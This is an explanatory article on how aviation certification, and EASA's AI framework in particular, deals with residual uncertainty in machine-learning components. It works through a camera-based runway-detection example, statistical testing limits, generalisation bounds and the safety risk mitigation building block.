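# Safety risk mitigation for residual uncertainty in certifying machine-learning components in aviation

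## How aircraft systems are certified and why machine learning leaves a gap

Safety risk mitigation is one of four building blocks in the framework for artificial intelligence in aviation that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing. EASA, which certifies aircraft and their equipment for the European Union, expects that some systems containing machine learning (software that gets its behaviour from training on data instead of rules written by a programmer) will lack some of the evidence it wants about how the trained model behaves. The company can then add protection around the model, such as a monitor that checks the output and switches to conventional equipment when it detects a possible problem. This protection is meant to cover residual risk, which is the risk left after the company has finished its planned assurance work.

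How much such a layer can make up for depends on what is missing, which is hard to see without knowing how ordinary certification works. Roughly, an authority wants to know that the hardware will fail rarely enough and that people developed the system carefully enough. Machine learning mainly makes it harder to show that the development was careful enough.

### A camera that finds the runway

Visual landing guidance is a useful example. EASA includes one such system, which it studied with the company Daedalean, among the use cases in its main guidance document, a concept paper on machine learning. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, also lists visual landing among the concrete uses of AI in aviation.

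In a simple version, a camera in the nose films the view ahead. For each image, a neural network outputs the pixel positions of the runway's four corners and an estimate of how likely it is that a runway is in view. Conventional software looks up the runway's real dimensions in a database and uses them with the four corner positions to calculate where the aircraft is relative to the touchdown point. It then smooths the result over successive images and sends guidance to the pilot's display or the autopilot. This is attractive because the airfield needs no radio landing aid.

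Nearly all the difficulty is in the network. With a lens that covers 60 degrees and an image 512 pixels wide, one pixel spans almost seven metres at a distance of three kilometres, so small errors in locating the runway's corners matter. Large errors can be hard to spot, because a network that mistakes a taxiway or a straight road for the runway may still return four plausible corners.

### Failure classes and assurance levels

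Certification starts from the consequences of failure. Engineers assess how each function's loss or malfunction would affect the aircraft and the people in it, and put each such "failure condition" in a class. EASA sets out the classes for large aeroplanes in the guidance to paragraph 25.1309 of its certification specifications, CS-25. The last column of the table below gives the development assurance level (DAL), which is the rigour the authority requires in development.

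| Failure class | Worst effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few occupants, or a crew too overloaded to do its job reliably | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in workload, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
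| Minor | Slight loss of margin or rise in workload | 10⁻³ (indicative) | D |
| No safety effect | None | No target | E |

The strictest figure, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, was derived from accident records. Historically, serious accidents from operational and airframe causes occurred about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. That gives one accident per ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, for all systems together. The drafters then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aeroplane has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance equally among them to get 10⁻⁹ for each. A separate rule forbids any design in which a single failure leads to catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

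In the landing system, losing guidance and receiving wrong guidance are different failure conditions. If the guidance is lost on a clear day, the pilot can land visually, and the failure would probably be classed as minor. If the guidance is thirty metres off to one side, with no warning, while the autopilot flies the last two hundred feet in fog, the failure would almost certainly be classed as catastrophic. The camera and the network could be identical in both cases, because severity depends on how the aircraft uses the output and who can notice an error.

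The probabilities in the table work well for parts that break at random. Test results and service records give a failure rate for a sensor or a power supply, and engineers combine those rates through a fault tree into a figure for the whole function. A design mistake has no such rate, because it is present in every copy of the product from the first day and takes effect whenever the right circumstances occur. For design mistakes, the authority therefore asks for rigorous development rather than a failure rate, and the assurance level sets how rigorous it must be. DO-178C, the current edition of the aviation software standard, has 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. Engineers assign a level to the function first, then to the hardware and software items that implement it, sometimes with a reduction if the architecture contains independent protections.

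### Assuring software through its development

Software does not wear out. Given the same inputs and internal state, it does the same thing every time, so its failures come from mistakes in the requirements, design or code. Testing alone cannot show that such failures are rare enough. To establish with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in 10⁹ hours, an engineer would need about 3 × 10⁹ hours, or 340,000 years, of realistic operation without a failure (the factor of 3 comes from e⁻³ ≈ 0.05).

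So authorities assess how the software was developed. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the standards involved: ARP4754 for system development, ARP4761 for the safety assessment that feeds into it, DO-178 for software and DO-254 for hardware. Engineers usually draw the process as a V. Down the left side, they break the system requirements into software requirements, then more detailed requirements, then code. Up the right side, they test each layer against the requirements at the same level.

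For traceability, the developer must link every requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement that calls for it. The developer writes tests from the requirements, then measures which code they exercise. If some code never runs, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may do something nobody asked for. Certification authorities worry most about the last possibility, and the measurement exists largely to catch it.

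Part of the landing system fits this scheme easily. For example, the requirement "below 200 feet, raise an alert if the aircraft is more than a set distance from the runway centreline" can be implemented in a few lines of code. A tester can try values on either side of both limits, and a reviewer can read the code in a minute and see that it implements the requirement and does nothing else.

### Where the chain breaks

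A developer can write a requirement for the network, such as "locate each runway corner to within two pixels", but cannot break it down into more detailed requirements. Nobody can specify, in terms of pixels, what a runway looks like in every light and from every angle, which is why machine learning is used. The developer instead collects labelled images, and an optimisation routine adjusts perhaps millions of parameters until the network's outputs come close to the labels.

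No individual parameter in a neural network corresponds to a requirement. A reviewer who reads the code finds the same multiplications and additions as in a network that has learned nothing useful. Tests that run all of the code are decent evidence that conventional software contains no unwanted function, but they are almost no evidence of this for a neural network, because one or two images will typically run all of its code.

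In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that the behaviour of machine-learning systems may be "difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements". Werner and colleagues similarly trace the shortcomings of existing standards to the shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development. In *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) also reports finding the relevant paragraphs of the specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for machine learning.

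The gap affects only part of the certification process. Once the developer freezes the parameters after training, the network is ordinary deterministic software running on ordinary hardware, and existing standards can address whether the chip computes what the model specifies. The safety assessment also works as before because it examines the function from outside. The missing evidence lies between the safety assessment and the implementation checks, and it would show that the network learned the function its developer intended, including on images that nobody tested.

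### EASA's framework

EASA's response has four building blocks, which EASA described in their present form in Issue 02 of the concept paper, published in March 2024:

- In the *AI trustworthiness analysis*, the applicant (the company seeking approval) describes the application and assesses its safety, information security and ethics, and must do so in full whatever the application.
- *AI assurance* covers the evidence about the model itself, through learning assurance, explanations for developers and investigators, and data recording.
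- *Human factors for AI* deals with explanations for the people who use the system in operation, and with how those people and the system work together.
- *AI safety risk mitigation* addresses the risk that remains when an applicant cannot open the "black box" far enough to meet every objective of the assurance and human factors blocks.

The second block matters most. EASA defines learning assurance as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that the developer has found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The result must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, with sufficient generalisation (performing adequately on operational data that the model never saw in development) and robustness (performing adequately under all foreseeable conditions). Learning assurance applies to the "AI/ML constituent", EASA's name for the trained model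 together with the software and hardware around it that support one function. In the landing system, that would include the network, the step that shrinks the camera image and the filter that smooths the corner positions.

EASA arranges development as a W, which is the familiar V with a second one inside it. The developer starts with requirements for the constituent, then decides what images to collect, labels them, checks the labels, and keeps a test set apart from the training images. After training, the developer measures the model's performance on the test set, which completes the first V. The second V begins when the developer converts the trained model into the form that will run on the aircraft, often on a small processor with less numerical precision. The developer must then verify the model again, because the conversion can change its behaviour, and test the complete constituent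 against the original requirements. EASA gives objectives for each step but, as Werner and colleagues point out, does not specify the tools or methods for meeting them. An industry standard with a fuller process, ED-324/ARP6983, was due for first publication in 2026.

Because there are no detailed requirements to test against, the developer judges whether the data are good enough by comparing them with the operational design domain (ODD). The ODD states the conditions in which the constituent must work, including the range of each parameter and the distribution of values within it. For the landing system, the parameters might include distance from the runway, angle to the centreline, height of the sun, visibility, runway surface and the state of the painted markings. If the ODD includes snow and the training set has only forty snowy images, the data do not represent the domain, and the developer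 has a specific defect to fix. The developer also uses the ODD to decide how the constituent should behave outside those conditions.

EASA and car makers use "operational design domain" (ODD) differently, which can confuse readers who know the term from self-driving cars. Car makers use it for the conditions in which the whole system operates. EASA calls those conditions the operational domain (OD) and uses ODD for the finer description at the level of the constituent. For the landing system, "daylight" might be enough for the OD, while the ODD would need the angle between the sun and the camera. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the 2026 draft of the concept paper, reports that EASA now describes the two domains together as a "proxy" for traceability. That seems a fair and modest description, because knowing that an image fell inside the ODD shows only that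 the network was supposed to handle it, whereas tracing a line of code to its requirement shows why the code is there.

The other half of the evidence is explainability, which EASA defines as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, at the right level of detail and the right time, on how an application produces its results. Different people need different information. An engineer or accident investigator studying a bad landing might want to know which parts of the image drove the corner estimates, and can spend weeks on the question. EASA calls this development and post-operational explainability. A pilot at three hundred feet has perhaps a second, and could use an outline of the detected runway drawn over the camera picture, with some sign of how far to trust it. EASA calls this operational explainability.

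### AI Levels and the limit on criticality

EASA also sorts applications by how much authority the machine has. At Level 1 the system assists, and the human makes every decision and carries out every action. The landing system would be at Level 1A if it only highlighted the runway on a display, and at 1B if it recommended going around for another attempt. At Level 2 the system can select and carry out actions while a human oversees it and can override it at any time. A landing system that steers the aircraft while the pilot supervises would be at this level, which EASA splits into cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). Level 3 gives the system full authority, with a human safeguarding it at 3A and no human supervision at 3B. By 2026 EASA had added a Level 0 for AI that gathers and analyses information in the background, with no direct contact with a user and no link to decisions.

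The AI Level describes how work is divided between human and machine. It is separate from the assurance level (DAL), which depends on how severe the effects of a failure could be. A Level 1 display can still have a hazardous failure condition if the pilot has no other information to rely on.

The DAL is currently the main limit on machine learning. In Issue 02, EASA notes that it has little operational experience with its own guidance, and that some of the methods for showing compliance at the highest levels of criticality do not exist yet. It will therefore initially accept only applications whose AI/ML constituents contain no items at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, where the training data have no labels, the highest level it will accept is D. For now, applicants also may not lower the assurance level of an item inside the constituent, though EASA says it will revisit this ban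 as it gains experience. These limits rule out the automatic landing in fog but still allow a landing aid whose worst failure is no more than major.

### The legal standing of EASA's documents

The concept papers are not binding. EASA presents Issue 02 as a first set of usable objectives and states that it is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". EASA can still give the material force in a particular project through a certification review item, a document in which EASA and the applicant settle a point that the existing rules leave open. It can also write a special condition, a requirement for one design that the normal specifications do not adequately cover. The foreword to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) reports that certification projects were already applying the first two concept papers in this way.

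EASA is developing general rules through rulemaking task RMT.0742. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, and its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that aviation rules take account of them. The task's terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work into four subtasks: a general framework, accompanying guidance, adaptations for the aviation domains named in Article 108, and adaptations for other domains such as aerodromes. All four subtasks build on Issue 02.

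The first product was Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a non-binding consultation draft that EASA published on 10 November 2025. It proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness for Level 1 and Level 2 systems. Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet responded to them by 10 September, and that a second proposal was to apply the general framework to individual domains. EASA's work programme, the *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026), had scheduled a formal opinion on the Article 108 domains for 2026 and a first deliverable on the other domains for the fourth quarter of that year.

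The concept paper has meanwhile moved ahead of the rulemaking. On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper planned under the current roadmap. It extends the guidance to Level 3, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. Until EASA finishes either this draft or the draft rules, a company seeking approval for a runway-finding camera can work from Issue 02 and whatever special condition EASA writes for its project.

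## What remains uncertain after learning assurance

Suppose the company with the runway-finding camera has finished its planned learning assurance. It has a frozen network, a description of the ODD, a test set and a measured error rate. Its residual uncertainty is whatever it still does not know about how the network will behave in service. To estimate the residual risk, the company would also need to know how often aircraft will meet situations where the network's behavior is uncertain, and what happens when the network gets them wrong.

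### Kinds of uncertainty

EASA distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, as when the training data leave part of the ODD uncovered, and the developer can reduce it by adding suitable data. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data themselves, such as sensor noise or inconsistent labels, and collecting more data cannot remove all of it. EASA relies on learning assurance to deal with epistemic uncertainty, and it asks the applicant to reduce aleatory uncertainty as far as practicable and assess its effects on the whole system.

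This distinction helps a developer decide whether to collect more images. It is less useful for deciding what a protective layer would have to do, because "epistemic" covers both gaps the developer has found and gaps nobody has noticed. The table below sorts the uncertainty by what is missing.

| What remains | Example in the landing system | Can the company measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| An objective only partly met | The company has tested robustness to fog but not to lens flare | It can list the missing evidence, but usually cannot say how much risk this adds |
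| A known error rate inside the ODD | The network badly misplaces a corner in one test image in 10,000 | Yes, down to a floor set by the number of independent test images |
| Inputs outside the ODD that go unrecognised | Smoke from a wildfire changes the look of the scene and nothing flags it | Partly: it can test detection on examples it thought of |
| A flawed ODD or dataset | The ODD has no parameter for wet runways that reflect the sky | It can measure label errors and coverage, but not the effect of a parameter nobody listed |
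| Behaviour nobody can explain | The network finds runways partly by the approach lights in front of them | It can study individual images, but gets no overall probability |

The known error rate is the easiest to work with, because the company can include it in the safety assessment. A flawed ODD is much harder to handle, because the test set usually shares the flaw. If nobody thought of reflective runways, the test set probably contains none, and the measured error rate won't include failures on them. EASA's reliance on learning assurance seems optimistic here, since developers can only collect data to fill gaps they know about. EASA asks applicants to reassess the ODD late in development and to record in-service data that would reveal wrong assumptions, but the in-service data become available only after aircraft are flying with the system.

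A network can also get a perfect test score and still behave in ways that nobody can explain. For example, a network that relies on approach lights will do well on every test image if all the airfields in the test set have them. An engineer might discover this shortcut by checking which parts of an image influence the output, but no test gives the probability that the network has learned another shortcut that nobody has looked for.

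### The cost of testing for rare errors

Even the error rate becomes hard to measure when it has to be very low. A frozen network is deterministic, so its failures are random only because nobody can predict which images the camera will deliver. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) accordingly defines a model's probability of failure as the total probability of all the inputs that it gets wrong. The rate therefore depends on the surroundings as well as the network. Two airlines with identical software could see very different rates if one flies to northern Norway in winter and the other flies around Spain.

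Suppose that each test image is an independent draw from the conditions of service and that the network gets an image wrong with probability p. The probability of seeing no errors in n images is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. To claim with 99% confidence that p is below 10⁻⁹, the company needs a test so long that a network with p = 10⁻⁹ would have at most a 1% chance of passing without an error:

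e⁻ⁿᵖ ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ ln(100)/p ≈ 4.6/10⁻⁹ = 4.6 × 10⁹ images.

That is the cheapest case. If the network makes a single error during the test, the requirement rises to about 6.6 × 10⁹.

Engineers often use a more general tool, Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any number of observed errors. It limits how far the average of n independent measurements, each between 0 and 1, is likely to lie from the true average. The probability that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this to 0.01 with ε = 10⁻⁹ gives

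n ≥ ln(100)/(2ε²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images,

or about seven billion years of filming at ten images a second. The number is so much larger because it grows with the square of the required precision. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold even for a quantity that is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, so it makes no use of the fact that very rare errors cause very little scatter in the results. It is a poor tool for tiny error rates, and the case against relying on testing should rest on the smaller figure.

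The catastrophic limit is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, not per image, so 4.6 billion images would not be enough, although one camera could deliver them in about 15 years and a fleet much sooner. At ten images a second, the limit corresponds to about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image if every error counts. Testing to that limit would take hundreds of thousands of years, as it would for conventional software. Computers can process stored images far faster than real time, but faster computers would not help much because someone has to collect and label the images first, and the images have to be independent. Ten frames from the same second of the same approach show almost the same scene, so the effective sample size is probably closer to the number of approaches than to the number of frames.

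Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered conventional software with an allowed failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. This implies an average of about 10¹⁰ hours between failures, so observing one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli also checked whether developers could save time by extrapolating from how fast a program improves as they remove bugs. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the six programs they analysed, finding the last necessary bug would take between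 45,000 and 680,000 years. Slow systems were an exception. A system that receives one input a day, and that engineers can test in a tenth of a second per input, would need only 1.3 years, but a flight control system typically gets at least ten inputs a second.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In their data from a command and control system, almost twelve times as much testing brought less than a fourfold increase in the average time between failures. They also cite some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

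A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the repaired program needs another long run without failures before anyone can be confident in it. This problem is probably worse for neural networks. A programmer can often confine a repair to a few lines of code, whereas retraining a network on the images it got wrong can change its answers to images it used to get right.

Littlewood and Strigini consider this strict target reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

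A better objection is that most systems have easier targets. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Since EASA rules out levels A and B for now, the relevant limits are 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for major failures and 10⁻³ for minor ones. Demonstrating these with 99% confidence would take about 460,000 and 4,600 hours of representative operation without a failure. A well-funded company could manage 4,600 hours. The larger figure is about six months of continuous flying for a hundred aircraft, which is more than most development programmes could manage, though an established fleet could accumulate it in service.

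Any such result would hold only for the conditions the test represents. A million hours of flawless operation in clear weather, for example, would provide almost no evidence about operation in snow. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that test cases must be statistically representative of operational use, and that engineers had no method for transferring a reliability estimate from one environment to another.

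### From errors per image to risk per hour

Developers usually measure a network's errors per image, while most aviation safety targets are per flight hour. If errors are independent and each one counts as a failure, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ,

where K is the number of images per hour. Take a network that gets one image in a million wrong, which sounds excellent. At ten images a second, K is 36,000 and the probability of failure in one hour is about 0.035. That is an error every 28 hours or so, and 35 times the indicative limit for a minor failure.

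Converting an error rate per case into a failure rate per hour depends on how often the system faces a case in which an error matters. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, give the example of a car that fails to recognise one obstacle in a thousand. This means 0.06 failures per hour in a city, where the car meets one obstacle a minute, and 0.001 in the countryside, where it meets one an hour. An aircraft might use a landing aid for only the last few minutes of a four-hour flight, which would also lower the failure rate per flight hour.

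The assumption that errors are independent usually matters more. Two networks could both get one image in a million wrong on average, with the first making isolated errors at random and the second making errors in runs of 100, for instance because the sun shines into the lens for ten seconds. Without filtering, the second network looks better because it has fewer error episodes, about 0.00036 per hour compared with 0.036 for the first.

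If a filter passes on an error only when three images in a row are wrong, the first network's expected rate falls to about 36,000 × (10⁻⁶)³, or 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ per hour. The second network's rate stays at 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ because every run of errors is long enough to pass the filter. The same measured error rate per image is therefore compatible with hourly risks that differ by a factor of ten billion, and a developer who reports only that rate has left out the information needed to tell which risk applies.

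The aircraft's own motion also filters out isolated errors. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) studied an uncrewed aircraft that follows the runway centreline as it taxies, using a wing-mounted camera. From each image, a network with more than two million parameters estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a conventional controller steers accordingly. The aircraft must stay within two metres of the centreline. One bad estimate barely moves it, and the controller can correct using the next image, but a series of estimates that are wrong in the same direction could steer it off the runway.

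Asaadi and colleagues therefore estimated the probability of staying within two metres, rather than the network's error rate. They used a dynamic Bayesian network, a probabilistic model in which the aircraft's position at each time step depends on its previous position and on the estimates the controller just used. This probability is closer to what a safety assessment needs, but estimating it requires a good model of the whole system. They fitted their model to flight-simulator data from the same set of environments that supplied the network's training and test data, so it doesn't account for conditions missing from those environments.

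### Deriving a requirement for the network

EASA wants performance metrics to give a conservative estimate of how likely each failure mode is, but acknowledges that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging. Pai observes that EASA's guidance does not specify how to derive a valid performance requirement from a safety target, and works through an example.

The example is an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft, adapted from an earlier safety assessment by Dmitriev and colleagues. A network examines images from a forward-facing camera for "No Entry" signs, and the system alerts the crew when the aircraft approaches one. Pai considers only the alert, not automatic braking. The pilot is supposed to see the sign anyway, so a missing alert is a minor failure with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree divides this limit among the possible causes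 and allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, mainly because a flight encounters two signs on average. Including the network in the fault tree departs from normal practice, which assigns such probabilities only to hardware.

The system has little time to detect a sign. The aircraft may taxi at up to 30 knots, the pilot takes three seconds to react, and the network has to spot signs from 85 metres away. Reacting and braking use up about 66 metres, which leaves roughly 1.2 seconds. The network processes twelve images in that time, and conventional software confirms a sign if at least six of them contain a detection. The system therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in seven or more images. If q is the probability of a miss in one image and misses are independent, the probability of missing the sign is

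P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) qⁱ (1 − q)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve.

This reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when q is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which brings the probability of missing a sign down to about 5 × 10⁻⁵. So the network can miss the sign in one image out of ten, which sounds terrible, and still meet the target comfortably on paper. (Dmitriev and colleagues had allowed misses in up to 19% of images with a threshold of five detections. Pai's formula allows about 17.7% for the same threshold.)

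Pai also calculates how many images the developer needs to trust the measured miss rate. The tolerance for measurement error is 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and the accepted probability that the error exceeds it is one in a thousand. Hoeffding's inequality then gives 26,393 independent images. This number is realistic mostly because the required precision is about one percentage point rather than one part in a billion.

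The weak point is the assumption that the twelve images are independent, because they come from about a second of video. Pai concedes that they are not, but argues that this is acceptable because the formula only sets the requirements. The developer must then verify the system on realistic, correlated sequences, and cannot use the formula to do so.

Suppose that on 2% of taxi runs, perhaps when the sun is low behind the sign, the network misses the sign in every image, and that on all other runs it misses the sign in 8.2% of images. Its average miss rate is 10%, so it meets the requirement per image. But it misses the sign entirely on at least 2% of runs, which is a hundred times the limit.

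Pai's requirements also include the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the complete component, so a developer who verifies all of them would catch this problem. Verifying that limit directly with 99% confidence would take about 23,000 independent approaches to a sign with no misses, which is much more work than collecting 26,393 images. The example also leaves out false alarms and assumes nothing in the scene resembles the sign. Pai accepts that the current requirements are more optimistic than they should be because they don't handle false positives and misclassifications.

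Still, the method seems better than choosing an accuracy target because it sounds high. It gives the developer a reason for the target and shows which assumption the target depends on.

### What generalisation bounds deliver

Pai's sample-size calculation is a simple example of a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data used to assess it. EASA has an objective that asks applicants to provide such bounds, and another that asks them to check the bounds with the test set. In general form, a bound guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that

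error in operation ≤ error in the sample + ε.

The probability 1 − δ refers to the choice of the sample. The developer may by chance draw an unrepresentative set of images, and δ is an upper limit on the probability of this.

One family of bounds uses the training data and a measure of how flexible the model is, called the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A more flexible model can fit its training data by memorising them, so good performance on those data is weaker evidence. In the version that EASA quotes, with dimension d and N training examples,

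ε = √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N].

For a network with a dimension of one million, trained on a million images, this gives ε ≈ 0.83. This guarantees only that the network's error rate in operation will be at most 83 percentage points higher than in training, which is useless. Delseny and colleagues estimate that a bound of 10⁻⁵ for a model with a dimension of 100,000 would need at least 10¹⁵ examples. They also note that most historical bounds do not explain why deep networks perform well in practice. The large ε therefore suggests that the bound is loose, and networks may generalise far better than it guarantees.

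EASA accepts that current bounds of this kind are often too large for neural networks, and allows applicants to use a separate test set instead. The bound then no longer depends on the size of the network. With 100,000 independent test images and 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives ε ≈ 0.005. If the network made no errors on those images, the calculation from the start of this section gives a much tighter limit of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. This approach requires a large test set that the developer has not used to train or choose the model.

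For a minor failure condition, a bound of this kind may be most of the evidence the applicant needs. But it covers only the average error on data from the same source as the sample. If images taken into a low sun make up 0.2% of the ODD and the network fails on half of them, those failures add only 0.1 percentage points to the average, even though the error rate for a pilot landing into that sun is 50%.

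EASA notes that these errors are averages and asks applicants to account for this. In one approach it describes, the developer looks for regions of the ODD where errors are unusually high, then restricts use there or adds protection. This works when the developer can identify the region and has enough images to study it.

The average also depends on how the developer counts errors. Delseny and colleagues note that the loss functions used in training and assessment usually ignore how a mistake affects safety. In their example, failing to detect a pedestrian counts the same as braking for one who is not there. A landing system could have the same problem if its metric weighted corner errors that place the aircraft too high the same as those that place it too low. Even a perfect metric would not help with an incomplete ODD, because the bound assumes that operational data come from the same distribution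 as the test data.

### A proposal for statistical certificates

Some researchers think statistics can go much further. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a two-stage certification scheme, modelled on aviation but intended for high-risk AI in general. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability and defines the range of input variations the certificate will cover. The developer then uses two existing statistical tools to check whether the network meets the limit.

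The first tool, RoMA, takes one image and generates many slightly altered versions, for example with added glare or noise. For each version, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these values follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the fitted curve to calculate how likely an alteration is to cause an error. The second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for many images of one category, averages the results, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error in the average. Neither tool needs access to the network's internals.

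Separating the decision about acceptable risk from the measurement is sensible because the authority has to commit to a number before it sees the results, and another laboratory can repeat the test. There is also some evidence that RoMA works at ordinary probabilities. Levy and Perl report that its estimates differed by less than 1% from exact calculations on small collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons.

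The case for certifying a rate of 10⁻⁹ is much weaker. Levy and Perl describe a car emergency braking system with this target but report no measurements from it. They say that developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size in advance. They do not give the result, which is the 2.3 × 10¹⁸ derived above.

RoMA has the same problem, even though it extrapolates from a fitted curve instead of counting errors. A tail probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a point about six standard deviations from the centre of a normal distribution, and a few thousand samples can test the curve's fit only much closer to the centre. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formal guarantee fails when the values are not normally distributed, and that random sampling could miss a narrow region of catastrophic errors.

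The procedure also starts only from images that the network classifies correctly. It measures how easily small changes upset a correct answer, and leaves out pedestrians whom the network misses to begin with. Levy and Perl compare the result, a probability per altered image, directly with a limit per operating hour. They propose weighting each type of disturbance by how often it occurs, but do not work out the conversion from a probability per image to a rate per hour.

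For now, the method looks more useful for testing robustness than for establishing an aircraft system's failure rate. An applicant could use it to compare two versions of a network or to find which kinds of glare cause problems. Levy and Perl exclude inputs outside the certified range from the guarantee, and would rely on an onboard monitor to detect them and trigger a fallback.

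## EASA's safety risk mitigation building block

An applicant that has only partly met some learning assurance or explainability objectives can gather more evidence, use the system in fewer conditions, or add protection around the network. EASA covers added protection in its safety risk mitigation (SRM) block, which takes up two of the 283 pages in Issue 02 of the concept paper and has only two objectives. Under SRM-01, the applicant decides whether the system needs an extra layer of protection, and if it does, the applicant provides it under SRM-02.

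### Why EASA expects gaps

EASA's first reason for the block is that it expects the "AI black box" to make it impractical to fully cover the explainability and learning assurance objectives for some applications. In Issue 01 (December 2021), EASA called "black box" a typical criticism of machine learning, because the models are so complex and opaque that they look unverifiable.

EASA's other reason is that AI is new to aviation. Until operators have experience with it, EASA wants precautions that protect the people on board, third parties and critical infrastructure. This reason should weaken with time, whereas opacity could remain a problem for as long as developers use neural networks. After five good years in service, a company could reasonably ask to remove a protection added only because the technology was new. It would have a weaker case for removing one added because nobody had tested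 the network against lens flare, unless its records included many landings with flare.

The argument from novelty is hard to reconcile with the scope of the block. EASA states that mitigation is "solely meant to address a partial coverage" of explainability and learning assurance objectives. Under the novelty argument, a system that has never flown in service needs precautions even if it meets every objective in full, but in that case there is no partial coverage for mitigation to address. EASA probably means that a lack of experience raises the standard for sufficient coverage, but it doesn't say so.

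EASA's stated aim is also a little puzzling. It wants mitigation to minimise the probability of the AI/ML constituent "producing unintended or unexplainable outputs", but a monitor that checks outputs cannot do this, because the network has already produced them. The monitor can only make a bad output less likely to reach the pilot or autopilot, which is presumably what EASA means, given the protections it goes on to list. The company would then need evidence of how often the network produces bad outputs and how often they get past the monitor.

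### SRM-01: deciding whether to add protection

The applicant addresses SRM-01 after defining the activities for all the other building blocks. It decides whether its coverage of explainability and learning assurance is sufficient or whether it needs a dedicated layer of protection to reduce the residual risks to an acceptable level.

The word "defined" lets the company decide during planning, before it has the results. Deciding early helps because a backup may need its own sensor and wiring, which are expensive to add late. But a plan shows only what evidence the company intends to collect. If the company plans a lens flare test and the network then does badly in it, the original decision rested on coverage that the company never achieved. SRM-01 has no step for revisiting the decision, though a careful applicant would do so anyway.

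EASA lists five considerations for the decision. The table applies them to a landing aid that only highlights the runway on a display and whose worst failure is classified as major.

| Consideration | EASA's guidance | The landing aid |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of explainability | No threshold | Engineers can study single images but cannot explain the network's behaviour in general |
| Coverage of learning assurance | No threshold | Robustness tests include fog but not lens flare |
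| Relevant in-service experience, if any | No amount specified | None |
| AI Level | A higher level makes mitigation more likely to be necessary | 1A, near the bottom of the scale |
| Criticality of the constituent | More involvement in critical functions makes mitigation more likely to be necessary | DAL C, the highest that EASA currently accepts |

These considerations can support different conclusions, and EASA gives no method for combining them. Under SRM-01, one engineer could argue that the aid needs protection because pilots often land towards a low sun and the system has no service record, while another could argue that a pilot who can see the real runway is enough protection.

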